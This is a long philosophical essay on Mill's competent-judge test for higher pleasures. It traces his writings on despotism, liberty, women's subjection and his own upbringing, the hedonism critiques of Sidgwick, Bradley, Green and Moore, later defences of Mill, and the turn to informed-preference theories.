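After defending the judges, Mill adds that their verdict is "by no means an indispensable condition" of accepting the utilitarian standard, which is the greatest happiness of everyone, not the agent's own. He allows that a noble character may not always make its possessor happier, but holds that it certainly makes other people happier. Utilitarianism could therefore achieve its aim only if people in general cultivated noble characters. He says this would hold even if each person gained only from the nobleness of others and her own nobleness were "a sheer deduction from the benefit", though he thought this last supposition too absurd to need refuting.

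The fallback replaces the bridge argument with a different one. A welfarist would still have a reason to encourage people to develop their characters, but because of the good they do for others, not because the life is good for those who live it. The argument would also apply to fewer activities. Nobleness of character is mainly a matter of moral sentiment, and Ruth could be kind and honest without ever opening a foreign novel again. Clara's translations please thousands of readers, but this argument supports encouraging them only as long as her readers would have nothing as good without her.

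## Mill on upbringing, despotism and who is fit to judge, 1859 to 1873

The candidates who compared Ruth's life with Clara's had grown up with some schooling and some choice about how to live. Apart from his remark about the "tender plant", Mill more or less assumes in *Utilitarianism* that such people exist. In four other works, published between 1859 and 1873, he describes in more detail how people gain or lose the abilities a judge needs. These accounts matter to the competent-judge test because a whole population may be quite content while living in conditions that leave almost nobody qualified to judge.

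### A good despot and a passive people

In Mill's day people often said that despotism would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill calls this a "most pernicious misconception". To show why, he grants its supporters good laws, light and fair taxes, and the best people in every office. He points out that the ruler would have to follow every branch of the administration in every district, with no more hours in the day than a labourer has. No king could manage this, though a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, perhaps could. Mill supposes that the ruler succeeds, and says that the country would then have "one man of superhuman mental activity" running all the affairs of a mentally passive people.

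Since Mill has conceded that the government is good, his main objection concerns its effect on the governed. Under absolute power, only the ruler's opinion on public matters has any force. Most people think hard only when they expect to make practical use of the result, so they will stop thinking about public affairs. They will know about them only as someone who has never handled a tool knows about a craft. Their moral feelings will also shrink, because people come to care about the things they do something for. "The food of feeling is action," Mill writes, and a person with nothing to do for his country will not care about it. A few scholars will still study for pleasure, and officials will learn some rules of administration. Everyone else will attend to their material interests and, once these are secure, to private amusement.

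Mill probably overstates how much people would lose under a despot. He says the prospect of practical use is the only sufficient incentive to mental effort for all but a few minds in a generation. But many people learn an instrument, play chess or read difficult novels without any such prospect, and Mozart found audiences among the subjects of an absolute monarch. Much of the intellect, imagination and feeling that Mill praised in *Utilitarianism* could survive in private life. His argument is stronger for the abilities people use in deciding things together, such as weighing evidence on a public question or considering how a law will affect strangers, because a despot takes away the occasion to use them.

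A good despot might try to prevent the damage by educating his subjects. Mill agrees that this would be the best excuse for despotism, but he doubts that such a despotism could last. Any education that makes people more than machines eventually leads them to claim control of their own actions. Even the Jesuits, he says, educated the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy well enough to give them an appetite for freedom. The despot might also allow a free press, elected councils and local self-government, but public opinion would then form and sometimes oppose him. He would have to either give way, and so become a constitutional king, or face a lasting conflict with his people.

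This makes it difficult to cite the contentment of the despot's subjects in the despot's favour. Subjects he has not educated know only a passive life, and Mill predicts that those he has educated will not stay content. The prediction has the merit that it could be proved false. An educated people who had governed themselves for years might calmly prefer a good despot, and their preference would count against Mill. However, as with the "tender plant", Mill could explain away the counterexample, here by replying that people who accept despotism never received a real education.

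Mill also argues that in an advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one, since he weakens people's energies more. Nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus, he says, left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius. This gives a welfarist a practical reason to value active citizens whether or not they enjoy being active, because passive people have no protection when a bad ruler succeeds a good one. The usual arguments for mental pleasures are also practical, and Mill found them insufficient.

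### Choosing a plan of life

Custom and kind advice can leave a person with as little to decide as a despot does. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill says that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty except the "ape-like" one of imitation. Someone who chooses for himself has to observe his circumstances, reason about what will follow, gather what he needs to decide, discriminate between the options, and then keep to his decision with firmness and self-control. Mill says these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. The passage therefore adds deliberation and choice to the higher faculties he lists in *Utilitarianism*.

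Mill also has an easier argument for letting people choose. They differ, so a way of life that suits one will not suit another, just as the same shoes will not fit everybody. But a guide who knew a person well enough could find him a life that suited him. Mill admits that someone might be guided "in some good path" and kept from harm without using his own judgment, but asks what that person's comparative worth as a human being would be.

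A perfectionist would ask this, but a welfarist wants to know whether the guided life is worse for the person who lives it. Suppose Clara's parents had chosen translation as her career when she was twelve, and had chosen well. She might now translate the same novels with the same skill and pleasure. She would still make hundreds of choices a day about words, rhythm and tone, so Mill exaggerates if he means that only a person who picks her own plan of life uses her judgment. But she would have missed practice in working out what she wants, which she might need if her eyesight failed or publishers stopped buying translations.

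It is harder to say whether she would also have missed something good in itself. In *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, Clark (2010) notes that Mill treats individuality in this chapter as part of well-being, not merely as a means to it. To support this by his own test, Mill would have to consult people who have lived both under guidance and by their own choices. He did so ten years later, in *The Subjection of Women* (1869).

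### Contentment among people raised to obey

The book attacks the legal and social subordination of women to men. Defenders of this subordination said that it suited women's nature and that women accepted it voluntarily. Mill refuses to treat either women's conduct or their acceptance as good evidence for these claims.

Mill writes that what people call the nature of women is "an eminently artificial thing", the result of forced repression in some directions and unnatural stimulation in others. He imagines a tree with one half in a vapour bath and the other half in the snow, whose owners believe that it grew into its shape by itself. If nobody teaches girls mathematics or lets women practise a profession, the shortage of female mathematicians and judges is no evidence of what women could do. Mill thinks nobody can know the natural differences between the sexes while people have seen the sexes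 only in their present relation to each other.

Women's acceptance of their position is no more informative. Mill points out that many women did not accept it and had petitioned Parliament for the vote. Others had good reason to keep quiet, since a wife who complained about her husband remained in his power. Mill also observes that people under a long-established power first complain of its abuses, and only later of the power itself.

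Mill also explains why some women were sincerely content. Men wanted women's affection as well as their obedience, so they used education to shape women's minds. Girls learned from their earliest years that a good woman submits to others and lives for them. Because a wife depended on her husband for nearly everything, attracting a man became the main aim of a girl's upbringing. A woman raised this way might truthfully say she wanted nothing else, but if the arrangement produced her contentment, her contentment is poor evidence that the arrangement is good for her. Since the 1980s philosophers have discussed similar cases as adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have.

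A wife who has never lived independently fails Mill's first condition for a judge, experience of both lives. *The Subjection of Women* also helps explain why consulting more such wives would add little. If the same upbringing has pushed a thousand women in the same direction, their agreement is hardly better evidence than the word of one, because their mistakes won't tend to cancel out as unrelated mistakes do in a large group.

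Setting their testimony aside does not show that they would prefer independence. For most of the book Mill does not claim that they would, and proposes removing the barriers to find out what women will do. He says there is no need to forbid them to do what they cannot do by nature. In the last chapter he goes further and argues that independence would make women happier, and he calls on men as the judges. He asks his male reader to remember leaving boyhood and the control of even loving elders, and asks whether he did not then feel twice as much alive. He also asks what citizen of a free country would give up his freedom in return for good and skilful administration. This is the same refusal to exchange that Mill describes in *Utilitarianism*, applied to freedom.

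These judges are better placed than Socrates was to judge the life of a pig, because every man has been a boy. But growing up brings a man more than freedom from his elders. At twenty-one he may also be enjoying his new strength and knowledge, and he has looked forward to independence throughout an upbringing that taught him that men govern themselves.

If upbringing can make dependent people love dependence, it can also make free people love freedom, which is a difficulty for Mill's whole argument. Other people help to shape everyone's character and tastes, including Clara's pleasure in a well-made sentence, so Mill needs to say which kinds of shaping make a person's testimony unreliable. He gives two grounds for suspicion in the case of women. The men who shaped their characters gained from the result, and they also closed off the alternatives. There is much less reason to suspect a teacher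 who gains little from Clara's love of novels and leaves her free to give them up. But both grounds are matters of degree, and Mill does not say how much shaping disqualifies a judge.

### Mill's own childhood and crisis

Mill's father, the historian and philosopher James Mill, directed almost all of his son's upbringing. In a letter written within two months of Mill's birth, quoted in Kinzer's *J.S. Mill Revisited* (2007), he challenged another new father to a race to raise the more accomplished and virtuous son, and resolved "to see what the power of education can do". Mill writes in his *Autobiography*, published in 1873, that he began Greek at three, by his family's account, and Latin in his eighth year. His father allowed him no holidays, in case he acquired a taste for idleness, and kept him away from other boys.

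Mill's father made him struggle with each problem before explaining it, and Mill credits this method with making him a thinker. For a long time, though, he still treated his father's opinion as the final standard. He was also hopeless at practical tasks. Alan Ryan (1974) reports that Mill was bitter about his clumsiness in passages he cut from his early draft. His father, who had never had trouble with tasks such as tying shoelaces, responded with sarcasm instead of help. Mill remarks that energetic people often have unenergetic children, because "the parents are energetic for them", and that his education had fitted him more "to know than to do". This is the argument against the good despot, applied to a family. Mill's upbringing also shows that a person's intellect can get very hard exercise while other abilities get almost none.

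In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty and had devoted himself to political reform, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every change he wanted happened at once, and realised that he would not. For months he took no pleasure in music or his favourite books. He blamed his education. His teachers had used praise and blame to attach pleasure to the right objects, but he thought these attachments were artificial and that the habit of analysis he had also learned wore them away. He felt equipped to pursue his aims but had no desire to.

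Mill's recovery began when he read the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel. He wept at a scene in which the young Marmontel, after his father's death, promises to be everything to his family. In 1828 he found in Wordsworth's poems a pleasure that anyone could share and that had no connection with struggle. This reassured him about other people's happiness as well as his own, because he had feared that if reformers succeeded and everyone became free and comfortable, the pleasures of life would disappear along with the hardship that kept them fresh.

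During the winter of 1826 Mill would have failed his own test for judges, since he could hardly enjoy poetry or anything else. Two years later he could enjoy both poetry and ordinary amusements. In 1861 he would describe the capacity for such enjoyment as easily killed, but his own had seemed dead and then revived. His recovery is a good reason not to exclude Ruth as a judge for life just because foreign novels now bore her.

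The crisis also shows that people raised under total direction can sometimes be fit to judge it. Mill was helped by his father, who had drilled him in finding the flaw in an argument, and by debating as a young man with people of quite different opinions. One of them, John Sterling, told Mill that he and others had thought him a "manufactured man", able only to repeat his lessons, until they heard him discuss Wordsworth. A child whose guardians taught no criticism and admitted no outsiders would have neither advantage. Mill thought his upbringing had put him a quarter of a century ahead of his contemporaries, but also that fear had dried up his affection for his father. He could not decide whether the severity had done him more harm or good.

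Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, thinks people can test a theory of the good by living according to it and seeing how they fare. Mill's youth tested Bentham's theory in this way, and on her account his crisis showed that the theory failed. It ranked pleasures only by quantity, so it could not explain what was missing from his life. He needed a theory that ranked some goods above others and gave a place to dignity, beauty and nobility. Anderson understands the higher pleasures as pleasures in recognising excellence, not as mere sensations. She judges a theory of the good partly by whether it helps people understand themselves and get through a crisis like Mill's.

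A follower of Bentham could object that the experiment had only one subject and did not separate the effects of Bentham's theory from those of a harsh father, a lonely childhood and years of overwork. Bentham's theory also implies that Mill's life was going badly that winter, because he was miserable. The failure was in James Mill's method of making a person happy. Mill seems to have agreed, since he says he never doubted that happiness was the end of life. He only came to think that people find it by aiming at something else, and that education must cultivate the feelings as well as the intellect. Anderson can reply that a theory has failed as a guide if people cannot live by it. That is a fair criticism of Bentham, but a theory can be a poor guide and still be right about what makes a life good.

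Clark connects the crisis more closely with the idea of artificial character. He argues that Mill's upbringing had starved his capacities for love and poetry and given him an "artificial, alien set of desires" that could not sustain him. Clark considers the objection that Mill had only exchanged one set of tastes for another, and answers that Mill experienced the change as liberation and as a discovery about himself. This is weak evidence, because converts to many creeds say the same of their conversions. Mill also kept the aims his father had taught him, and reports that one sign of his recovery was renewed excitement in working for his opinions and the public good. His trouble may have been that he had nothing else to enjoy, rather than that the desire for reform was foreign to him.

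The story itself also calls for some caution. As Ryan points out, Mill began writing it at forty-seven, the dates he gives for the crisis are inconsistent, and nobody else knew about it at the time. Kinzer adds that Mill wanted to show that people can help to form their own characters, so he needed to describe himself as escaping from his father's design. If a wife's contentment needs scrutiny because others taught her to feel it, Mill's account of his own liberation also needs some, because his philosophy depends on it.

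### The power to certify judges

If contentment does not always count as evidence, somebody has to decide whose contentment to ignore. That person has considerable power, because he can dismiss satisfied people as stunted and dissatisfied people as ignorant. Mill excluded a large part of humanity from self-rule on grounds of this kind. In *On Liberty* he restricts the principle of liberty to people in the maturity of their faculties, which leaves out children and whole societies that he calls backward. He considers despotism legitimate for "barbarians" if it aims at their improvement and achieves it.

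In the first chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill says that a "rude people" may need a largely despotic government. He includes the Hindus among peoples fit for only limited freedom, because he says they will lie under oath to protect a man who has robbed them. He worked from 1823 to 1858 for the East India Company, which governed much of India. In Britain he wanted to withhold the vote from adults who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, and to give extra votes to the educated.

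These opinions are hard to reconcile with *The Subjection of Women*. If the conduct of subject people does not show what they could do, this must be as true of Indians as of wives. Mill partly recognises this when he says that such habits usually come from earlier bad government. Yet his remedy is more government without consent, which his own argument about the good despot implies will make people more passive.

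Some of this criticism applies to Mill's politics more than to his test. A person can be a poor judge of two pleasures and still be entitled to vote and to run her own life. Ruth's opinion of foreign novels does not count on the panel, but nobody may force her back to work, since *On Liberty* forbids compelling an adult for her own good. The danger is greater when a government uses the judges' verdict to decide what children should learn or which arts to subsidise, and greatest for the people to whom Mill denies the protection of liberty.

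Mill's best reply is that his remedy for incompetence is education and participation. People can acquire every qualification of a judge, so a society with too few judges should try to produce more. He wanted every child educated, and he thought that serving on juries and in parish offices taught ordinary people to consider interests other than their own. He accepted absolute power only as a temporary measure, and only if the ruler used all of it to remove obstacles to freedom, as Solon did in Athens. He also believed that real education makes people demand control of their own affairs, so a guardian who succeeds should soon lose power. The number of people the guardian excludes ought therefore to fall, which provides a rough check on his good faith.

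The reply answers the charge that Mill wanted a permanent class of judges, but it leaves open who decides when the pupils are ready. The guardians have an interest in finding them unready, just as men had an interest in believing that women were naturally submissive. And if people acquire political judgment mainly by taking part in politics, keeping them out until they have it could keep them out for ever. Mill observes that people "learn to do things new to them". Letting them take part early, and expecting some mistakes, would be more consistent with this.

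The comparison with childhood also fails here, because Mill set no date for the people of India to come of age. An English child reached an age fixed by law, after which he could say what he thought of his upbringing and live differently, as Mill did.

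## The charge that Mill abandoned hedonism, 1874 to 1903

Suppose Mill could find judges nobody objects to. They have lived both ways and still enjoy both, no guardian chose them for their opinions, and nearly all of them prefer Clara's life of translating novels to Ruth's life of comfort. Between 1874 and 1903, the British philosophers Henry Sidgwick, F. H. Bradley, T. H. Green and G. E. Moore argued that Mill would still face a difficulty. They all asked what a hedonist is entitled to conclude from such a preference.

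Their objection is a dilemma. If translating is the better pleasure because it is more pleasant, then it is better by Bentham's measure, and Mill's talk of quality adds nothing. If it is better for some other reason, for instance because it is nobler, then pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life good, and Mill has given up hedonism. Sidgwick was a hedonist and wanted to make the theory consistent, while the other three wanted to refute it.

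### Whether pleasures can differ except in amount

In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick argued that we call all pleasures by one name because they share one property, pleasantness, and that we can therefore compare any two of them by how pleasant they are. A person who wants only pleasure must always prefer the more pleasant experience. Sidgwick therefore accepted the remark about push-pin and poetry that Mill had attributed to Bentham.

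Sidgwick also showed that a hedonist who counts only quantity can still say a lot about quality. People often use "a pleasure" for a whole state of mind that is partly painful or leads to pain later, and such a pleasure is inferior because the pain reduces the total. Strong sensations are also not always very pleasant. A hot bath may absorb Ruth and still please her less than a quieter, more delicate feeling. Sidgwick even allowed that one kind of pleasure might be so pleasant that the least amount of it outweighed any amount of another, though he thought people ordinarily assume otherwise. People who say that the pleasures of affection are better than those of appetite often mean only that they are more pleasant.

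Mill may instead mean that the higher pleasures are nobler although less pleasant. In that case, Sidgwick says, Mill prefers them for a reason unrelated to pleasure, and his method is "a perplexing mixture of Intuitionism and Hedonism". Bronaugh (1974) quotes a similar complaint from Sidgwick's history of ethics. Sidgwick could not see how a man who chooses the less pleasant of two pleasures for its quality still has the greatest pleasure as his standard.

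Bradley's *Ethical Studies* (1876) reaches the same conclusion by asking what "higher" means. The word compares things on some scale. If the scale is the amount of pleasure, a higher pleasure is just a larger one. If it is not, the scale lies outside pleasure, and anyone who uses it has abandoned hedonism. They have also given up the greatest total of pleasure as the test of right action, because a smaller total might now be better.

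In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore compared pleasure with colour. Someone who says that colour is the only thing good in itself has no reason to prefer red to blue, since both are colours, unless red is somehow more of a colour. If he prefers red anyway, he must value something that blue lacks, and therefore something besides colour. Moore thought that Mill was in the same position when he preferred one kind of pleasure to another.

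The analogy is less decisive than it looks. "Only pleasures are good" does not imply that equal amounts of any two pleasures are equally good, just as a rule that a gallery may show only paintings does not imply that all paintings are equally good. Moore's conclusion follows only if pleasures are good solely because they are pleasant, and if pleasantness varies only in amount. Mill seems committed to the first assumption, since he says that everything desirable is desirable for the pleasure in it or the pleasure it leads to. His defenders have attacked the second.

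Moore also argued from the word "prefer". Mill says later in *Utilitarianism* that to think of something as desirable and to think of it as pleasant are the same thing, and that nobody can desire anything except in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant. If so, judges who prefer translating must find it more pleasant. If "prefer" means something else, the judges are directly judging that translating is better, whether or not it is more pleasant or more desired. Moore believed that all knowledge of what is good in itself rests on direct judgments of this kind, but a hedonist who relies on them must also accept them when they go against pleasure.

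Moore also suspected that the phrase "a pleasure" had misled Mill. A sensual indulgence, he said, is an excitement of the senses together with the pleasure it causes. Someone who ranks it below another indulgence containing equal pleasure must therefore be objecting to the excitement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* raises a related difficulty. Mill counts music and health among pleasures, which are activities or conditions rather than feelings. A traditional hedonist can value music and health only for the feelings they produce.

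Crisp's *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997) defends Mill by noting that Mill regularly contrasts pleasures with pains. Someone who enjoys punting can call it one of her pleasures, but someone who hates housework cannot call it one of her pains. Mill therefore probably means experiences by both words, though Crisp offers this reading only tentatively. On this reading, Mill is a hedonist about what is good, but he still has to explain why one experience can be better than another that is equally long and intense.

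### What the preference proves

Green discussed Mill in the most detail, in his *Prolegomena to Ethics*, published in 1883, the year after Green's death. He first explains that readers find Mill persuasive because they already think a person who uses his intellect and conscience is better than a sensualist, so they readily believe that person's pleasures are better too. But a hedonist cannot argue in this order, because on his theory one person or faculty is better than another only by producing more pleasure. He has to establish the amount of pleasure first.

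Without these assumptions, Green argues, the test establishes much less. If people always desire most what they expect to please them most, Clara's preference shows that translating gives her more pleasure than comfort would, but it shows nothing about Ruth. Clara's acquaintance with both lives does not help, because she may enjoy an idle afternoon less than someone whose main pursuit is idleness. To compare the two pleasures in general, a hedonist would have to consider how intense each is for the people who enjoy it most intensely, then weigh that intensity against Bentham's other measures. Green thought this calculation very hard and left open whether anyone could do it, but he saw no other way for a hedonist to rank pleasures.

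This is a serious objection to the bridge argument because it applies even when the judges are fully qualified. Mill partly answers it by requiring judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, which excludes someone who enjoys idleness only half-heartedly. But a judge's preference ranks two of her own experiences, and a judge who enjoys comfort and translation equally well by her own standards may still enjoy comfort less than Ruth does.

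### The argument from dignity

Mill said that a "sense of dignity" best explains why the judges refuse to sink to a lower kind of life. Green's main argument is about what sort of motive this sense of dignity could be.

A hedonist would like the judges' motive to be a desire for the pleasure of feeling superior to a fool or a rascal. A strict follower of Bentham could then explain their choice without mentioning quality. Using the intellect would be what Bentham called a fruitful pleasure, because it also brings the pleasure of feeling superior. Green thinks this a poor account of why a decent person would refuse to become selfish, even if convinced that the change would spare him much discontent. It also wouldn't show that the decent person is happier, because the fool, by his own standards, has just as good a chance of feeling superior and has less to be discontented about.

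Green concludes that the motive is "a desire to be worthy", which is different from a desire to enjoy being worth more than other people. He thinks Mill missed the difference because he misunderstood how desire is related to pleasure. Eating pleases a hungry man because he is hungry, but he did not become hungry in order to have that pleasure. In *Othello*, Iago can enjoy seeing Othello ruined only because he already wants it. Similarly, the misery Clara would feel if she gave up her work and the pleasure she takes in finishing a good page both depend on her already wanting to live in a way she thinks worthwhile.

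Mill calls things that people want for their own sake, such as virtue, "part of happiness". Green accepts this if it means only that a person who wants such a thing cannot be completely happy without it. He denies that she therefore wants it as a pleasure, because her expectation of pleasure follows from her desire. Mill's kind of hedonism requires the expectation of pleasure to produce the desire.

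The whole argument, with its steps made explicit, runs as follows.

1. The judges prefer the active life because of their sense of dignity.
2. A sense of dignity is a desire to be worthy, not a desire for a pleasant feeling.
3. A person can want to live worthily only if she thinks that some lives have more worth than others, whatever she happens to prefer and however pleasant they are.
4. The judges therefore prefer the active life because they see worth in it, so their preference cannot be what gives it that worth.
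5. If they are right about its worth, something besides pleasure makes a life good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this argument with a question in Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro says that the pious is whatever all the gods love, and Socrates asks whether they love it because it is pious or whether it is pious because they love it. If the gods love an act because it is pious, it must already be pious, so their love cannot explain its piety. If they have no reason for loving it, piety depends on a whim. Similarly, if Mill's competent judges prefer the active life for its dignity, their agreement cannot be what makes it valuable. The constitutive reading of the test is therefore hard to reconcile with Mill's own explanation of the judges' preference.

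A hedonist could answer the comparison by saying that the judges simply like translating more. Most people like warmth more than cold without thinking it worthier, and nobody calls that preference a whim. Mill could have said the same about the higher pleasures, but he ruled this answer out when he explained the preference for them by a sense of dignity.

Green's argument also proves less than a perfectionist might hope, because it shows only that the judges see worth in the active life, not that the life has it. They could be wrong. Mill's *The Subjection of Women* describes how an upbringing can teach people to see worth in submission. The judges' motive also leaves open which life is more pleasant. A hedonist can agree that Clara wants to be worthy and still hold that her life is good because of the pleasure she gets from living accordingly. But if she chose that life in order to be worthy,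 her choice, like that of Shaftesbury's virtuous judges, is no evidence that it is the more pleasant one.

Green defines the good as what satisfies desire, but he also holds that good things please us because they are good. His theory therefore faces a version of Socrates' question, whether a thing is good because it satisfies a desire or satisfies the desire because it is good. He replies by distinguishing what merely seems good from the true good, in which the effort of a moral agent "can really find rest". He concedes that we learn little from this until someone explains what a moral agent is. Green thus gives a strong reason to doubt that Mill's judges care only about pleasure, but he does not independently prove what they ought to care about.

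### Quality as part of how pleasant a pleasure is

For a long time most philosophers thought the critics had won. In 1893 Bradley said that one reason for not reprinting his book was the "decay of those superstitions" it had attacked. As late as 1974, Bronaugh wrote that criticism of Mill had more or less settled on Sidgwick's conclusion.

Crisp replies that the dilemma begs the question. He thinks Mill, apparently unlike Hutcheson, was a hedonist about both which things are good and what makes them good. Crisp holds that Mill could still consistently distinguish higher from lower pleasures, because the nature of an experience can affect how pleasurable it is. A pleasure that lasts four minutes is better, other things being equal, than one that lasts two, even though lasting four minutes does not make an experience good, since a headache can last that long too. Crisp suggests that being mental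 or noble can likewise make an experience more pleasurable, and therefore better, without being good in itself.

Nicholas Sturgeon proposed a similar defence in 2010. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, the size of a pleasure depends on both its quantity, which combines intensity and duration, and its quality. One pleasure can therefore be greater than another without being longer or more intense, just as one field can be larger than another without being longer, if it is wider. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, also treats quality and quantity as independent properties, and compares them with the quality and quantity of wine, where a drinker may give up some of one to get more of the other.

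Suppose that an hour in the bath has an intensity of 6 and an hour of translating has an intensity of 4. Bentham would choose the bath. If translating also has a quality of 2 and bathing a quality of 1, and we multiply intensity by quality, translating scores 8 and the bath still scores 6. Two hours in the bath would score 12, more than the hour of translating. On this account, Mill accepts that the higher pleasure is better because it is more pleasant, but denies that this turns quality into quantity.

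The difficulty is explaining where the 2 comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that it is unclear why using a higher faculty should make a feeling more pleasurable. If pleasurable feelings are those a person prefers and would like to prolong, a strong preference might be enough to show that one feeling is more pleasurable than another. But Mill says that the judges prefer the higher pleasure even though they know it brings more discontent, which suggests that it may not be more pleasurable even for them. Even if it is, it may not be more pleasurable for someone who is not a competent judge.

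Crisp answers that explanation has to stop somewhere. Bentham could not explain why longer and more intense pleasures are better, and a person who values self-realisation cannot explain why it is good. Mill may likewise treat it as a basic fact that some kinds of experience are more enjoyable by nature. This is a fair point about consistency, but Mill's claim is a weak place to stop because people dispute it. Nearly everyone who compares a long pleasure with a short one agrees that the longer is better, whereas Bentham and Mill disagreed about poetry.

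Crisp himself admits that something is missing from Mill's account. Mill insists that nobility adds nothing to an experience that is not enjoyable, even though it can make an enjoyable one better, and it is natural to ask why. Duration does not raise the same question, because nobody thinks that mere length would improve a life, while many people think that nobility would. Crisp also notes that Bentham understood pleasantness as a feeling common to all pleasures, which a person can notice by introspection. The mere nature of an activity could not increase that feeling, so Mill needs a different idea of pleasantness, which he never explains.

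### A scale without a calculus

Rex Martin's *A Defence of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism* (1972) draws on an interpretation that the Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood gave in 1933. Collingwood read Mill as saying that pleasures form a scale on which the higher are more pleasant than the lower. Sidgwick could have agreed with this. But Collingwood thought that things at different points on such a scale differ in kind as well as in degree, so no common unit measures the distance between them. On this view, a higher pleasure is better because it is more pleasant, but being more pleasant does not mean containing more units of pleasure.

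Collingwood thought Mill's claim was true but "fatal to the project of a hedonistic calculus", and Martin takes him to have meant any calculus at all. Clara could perhaps do without a calculus in choosing how to live, but a utilitarian government could not so easily decide without one whether to spend its money on a library for two hundred people or on public baths for two thousand. It could say which pleasure ranks higher, but not whether the lower one would outweigh it if ten times as many people enjoyed it.

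Henry West defended Mill in a 1976 article, also called *Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, and returned to the subject in *An Introduction to Mill's Utilitarian Ethics* (2003). A defender of Mill can find some help in Sidgwick's own definition of pleasure as a feeling that the person who has it apprehends as desirable, considered merely as a feeling. On this definition, pleasures do not need to share an ingredient in the way that sweet drinks share sugar, and a person might find a feeling desirable for its particular character as well as for its strength.

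Sidgwick could reply that the more desirable feeling is then by definition the more pleasant one, so pleasures still differ only in degree. That is correct, but the degree no longer depends only on the intensity and duration that Bentham measured. Mill would have lost very little by accepting this reply, except the right to generalise. If the pleasantness of a feeling depends on how desirable it seems to the person who has it, Clara's experience of translating is no guide to Ruth's unless the two women respond alike.

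### Pleasure in one's own character

Roderick Long, in *Mill's Higher Pleasures and the Choice of Character* (1992), accepts that the superiority of the higher pleasures is ultimately a matter of quantity, but he distinguishes choosing a pleasure from choosing what kind of person to be. People take pleasure or pain in their own character, and on Long's interpretation the higher pleasures are better because people take more pleasure in the character that goes with them.

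Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an hour of comfort would give Clara 12 units of pleasure and an hour of translating gives her 8. If living for comfort would also lower her satisfaction with herself by 10 units, she does better to translate, although comfort by itself is the greater pleasure. She seems to prefer the smaller pleasure for its quality if we compare only the two hours, but she prefers the way of life with the larger total.

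Long also uses arithmetic to explain how Socrates can be happier than a pig yet less contented. He gives Socrates 30 units of pleasure and 10 of pain, and the pig 6 of pleasure and 1 of pain. Their balances are 20 and 5, so Socrates is four times as happy. But Long takes contentment to be the absence of pain, and by that measure the pig is ten times as contented. The example shows that Mill's distinction between happiness and contentment needs no special theory of quality, though it does not show that the real balances are anything like these.

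This interpretation keeps Mill a hedonist and gives the sense of dignity a definite role in his argument. It resembles the account Green had considered and rejected, in which higher pursuits are better because they bring the extra pleasure of feeling superior. Long's version is more plausible, since a person can be glad to be honest or well read without comparing herself to anybody. Green would still say she is glad because she already thinks these qualities worth having.

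Long considers a different objection, that moral feelings should not rest on the agent's own pleasure. He replies that for Mill the general happiness justifies the virtues, while each person's motive for virtue is her own happiness, which can include the happiness of others. This reply is consistent, but it relies on Long's reading that Mill thought people desire only their own happiness, a reading other scholars reject.

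A more serious problem is that pleasure in one's character depends on what one admires. Ruth is not ashamed of her life. If she is proud of having escaped deadlines at forty-five, she gets the same added pleasure from her baths that Clara gets from her novels, and Long's arithmetic may favour staying as she is.

### Consequences for the bridge argument

If the active life is better because it is more pleasant, the bridge argument rests on the judges' tastes. A welfarist can treat those tastes as evidence of what everyone is likely to enjoy, including people who have never tried a thing and so cannot provide that evidence about themselves. Long thinks this is what Mill intended. Such evidence is a good reason for teaching children languages and music, but a weaker one for telling Ruth, who has tried both lives, that she has chosen badly. The argument also favours the higher faculties only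 as long as most judges happen to enjoy using them more.

If the active life is better because it is nobler, the conclusion applies to Ruth as much as to Clara, whatever Ruth's tastes. But the argument now assumes that using one's faculties is good in itself, so it gives a welfarist who doubted this no new reason to believe it. The judges can still testify that they see worth in the active life. Whether their testimony should persuade the welfarist depends on whether they are better than she is at recognising worth, and having enjoyed two pleasures does not obviously make them so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Mill is most consistent if he accepts that the active life is better because it is nobler and holds that happiness consists in exercising the higher capacities, which makes him a perfectionist about welfare.

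Crisp and Sturgeon give the bridge argument its best chance of avoiding both results. If using a higher faculty makes the pleasure itself greater, a hedonist has reason to care about the faculties without first assuming that they are good. But this helps with Ruth only if an hour of translating would be more pleasant *for her* than an hour in the bath, even if it felt no more intense and she had no wish to prolong it, and she could reasonably ask how she would notice the difference.

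## The judge rebuilt as a fully informed self, 1971 to 2014

Clara's enjoyment of translating is doubtful evidence about Ruth, because the two sisters may enjoy different things. From 1971 onwards, several philosophers avoided this difficulty by replacing the panel with one judge, the person herself. On their view, the better life for Ruth is the one she would want for herself if she were fully informed about the lives open to her. Philosophers often call this informed-preference theory a full-information account. It also avoids the dilemma that critics such as Green and Moore put to Mill, because it does not say that an informed person would want only pleasure.

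Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits Mill with helping to inspire these theories. He reads Mill's test constitutively, taking its root idea to be that if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for her, whatever else is true of the two. Sobel also supposes that Mill had stopped identifying a person's good with pleasure, which Mill would have denied. But his reading seems right as an account of what later philosophers took from Mill.

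The change turns the bridge argument's first premise, that a person's good depends on what she would prefer if fully acquainted with the alternatives, into a definition. The second premise, that such people prefer a life that exercises the higher faculties, becomes a psychological claim that needs its own support. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed a version of each in the same book.

### The Aristotelian Principle

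In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) holds that people enjoy exercising their developed abilities, other things being equal. They enjoy it more the further they have developed an ability, or the more complex its exercise is. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess. Rawls calls this the Aristotelian Principle because Aristotle implied much of it, and he adds that Mill "comes very close to stating it" in his pages on the higher pleasures.

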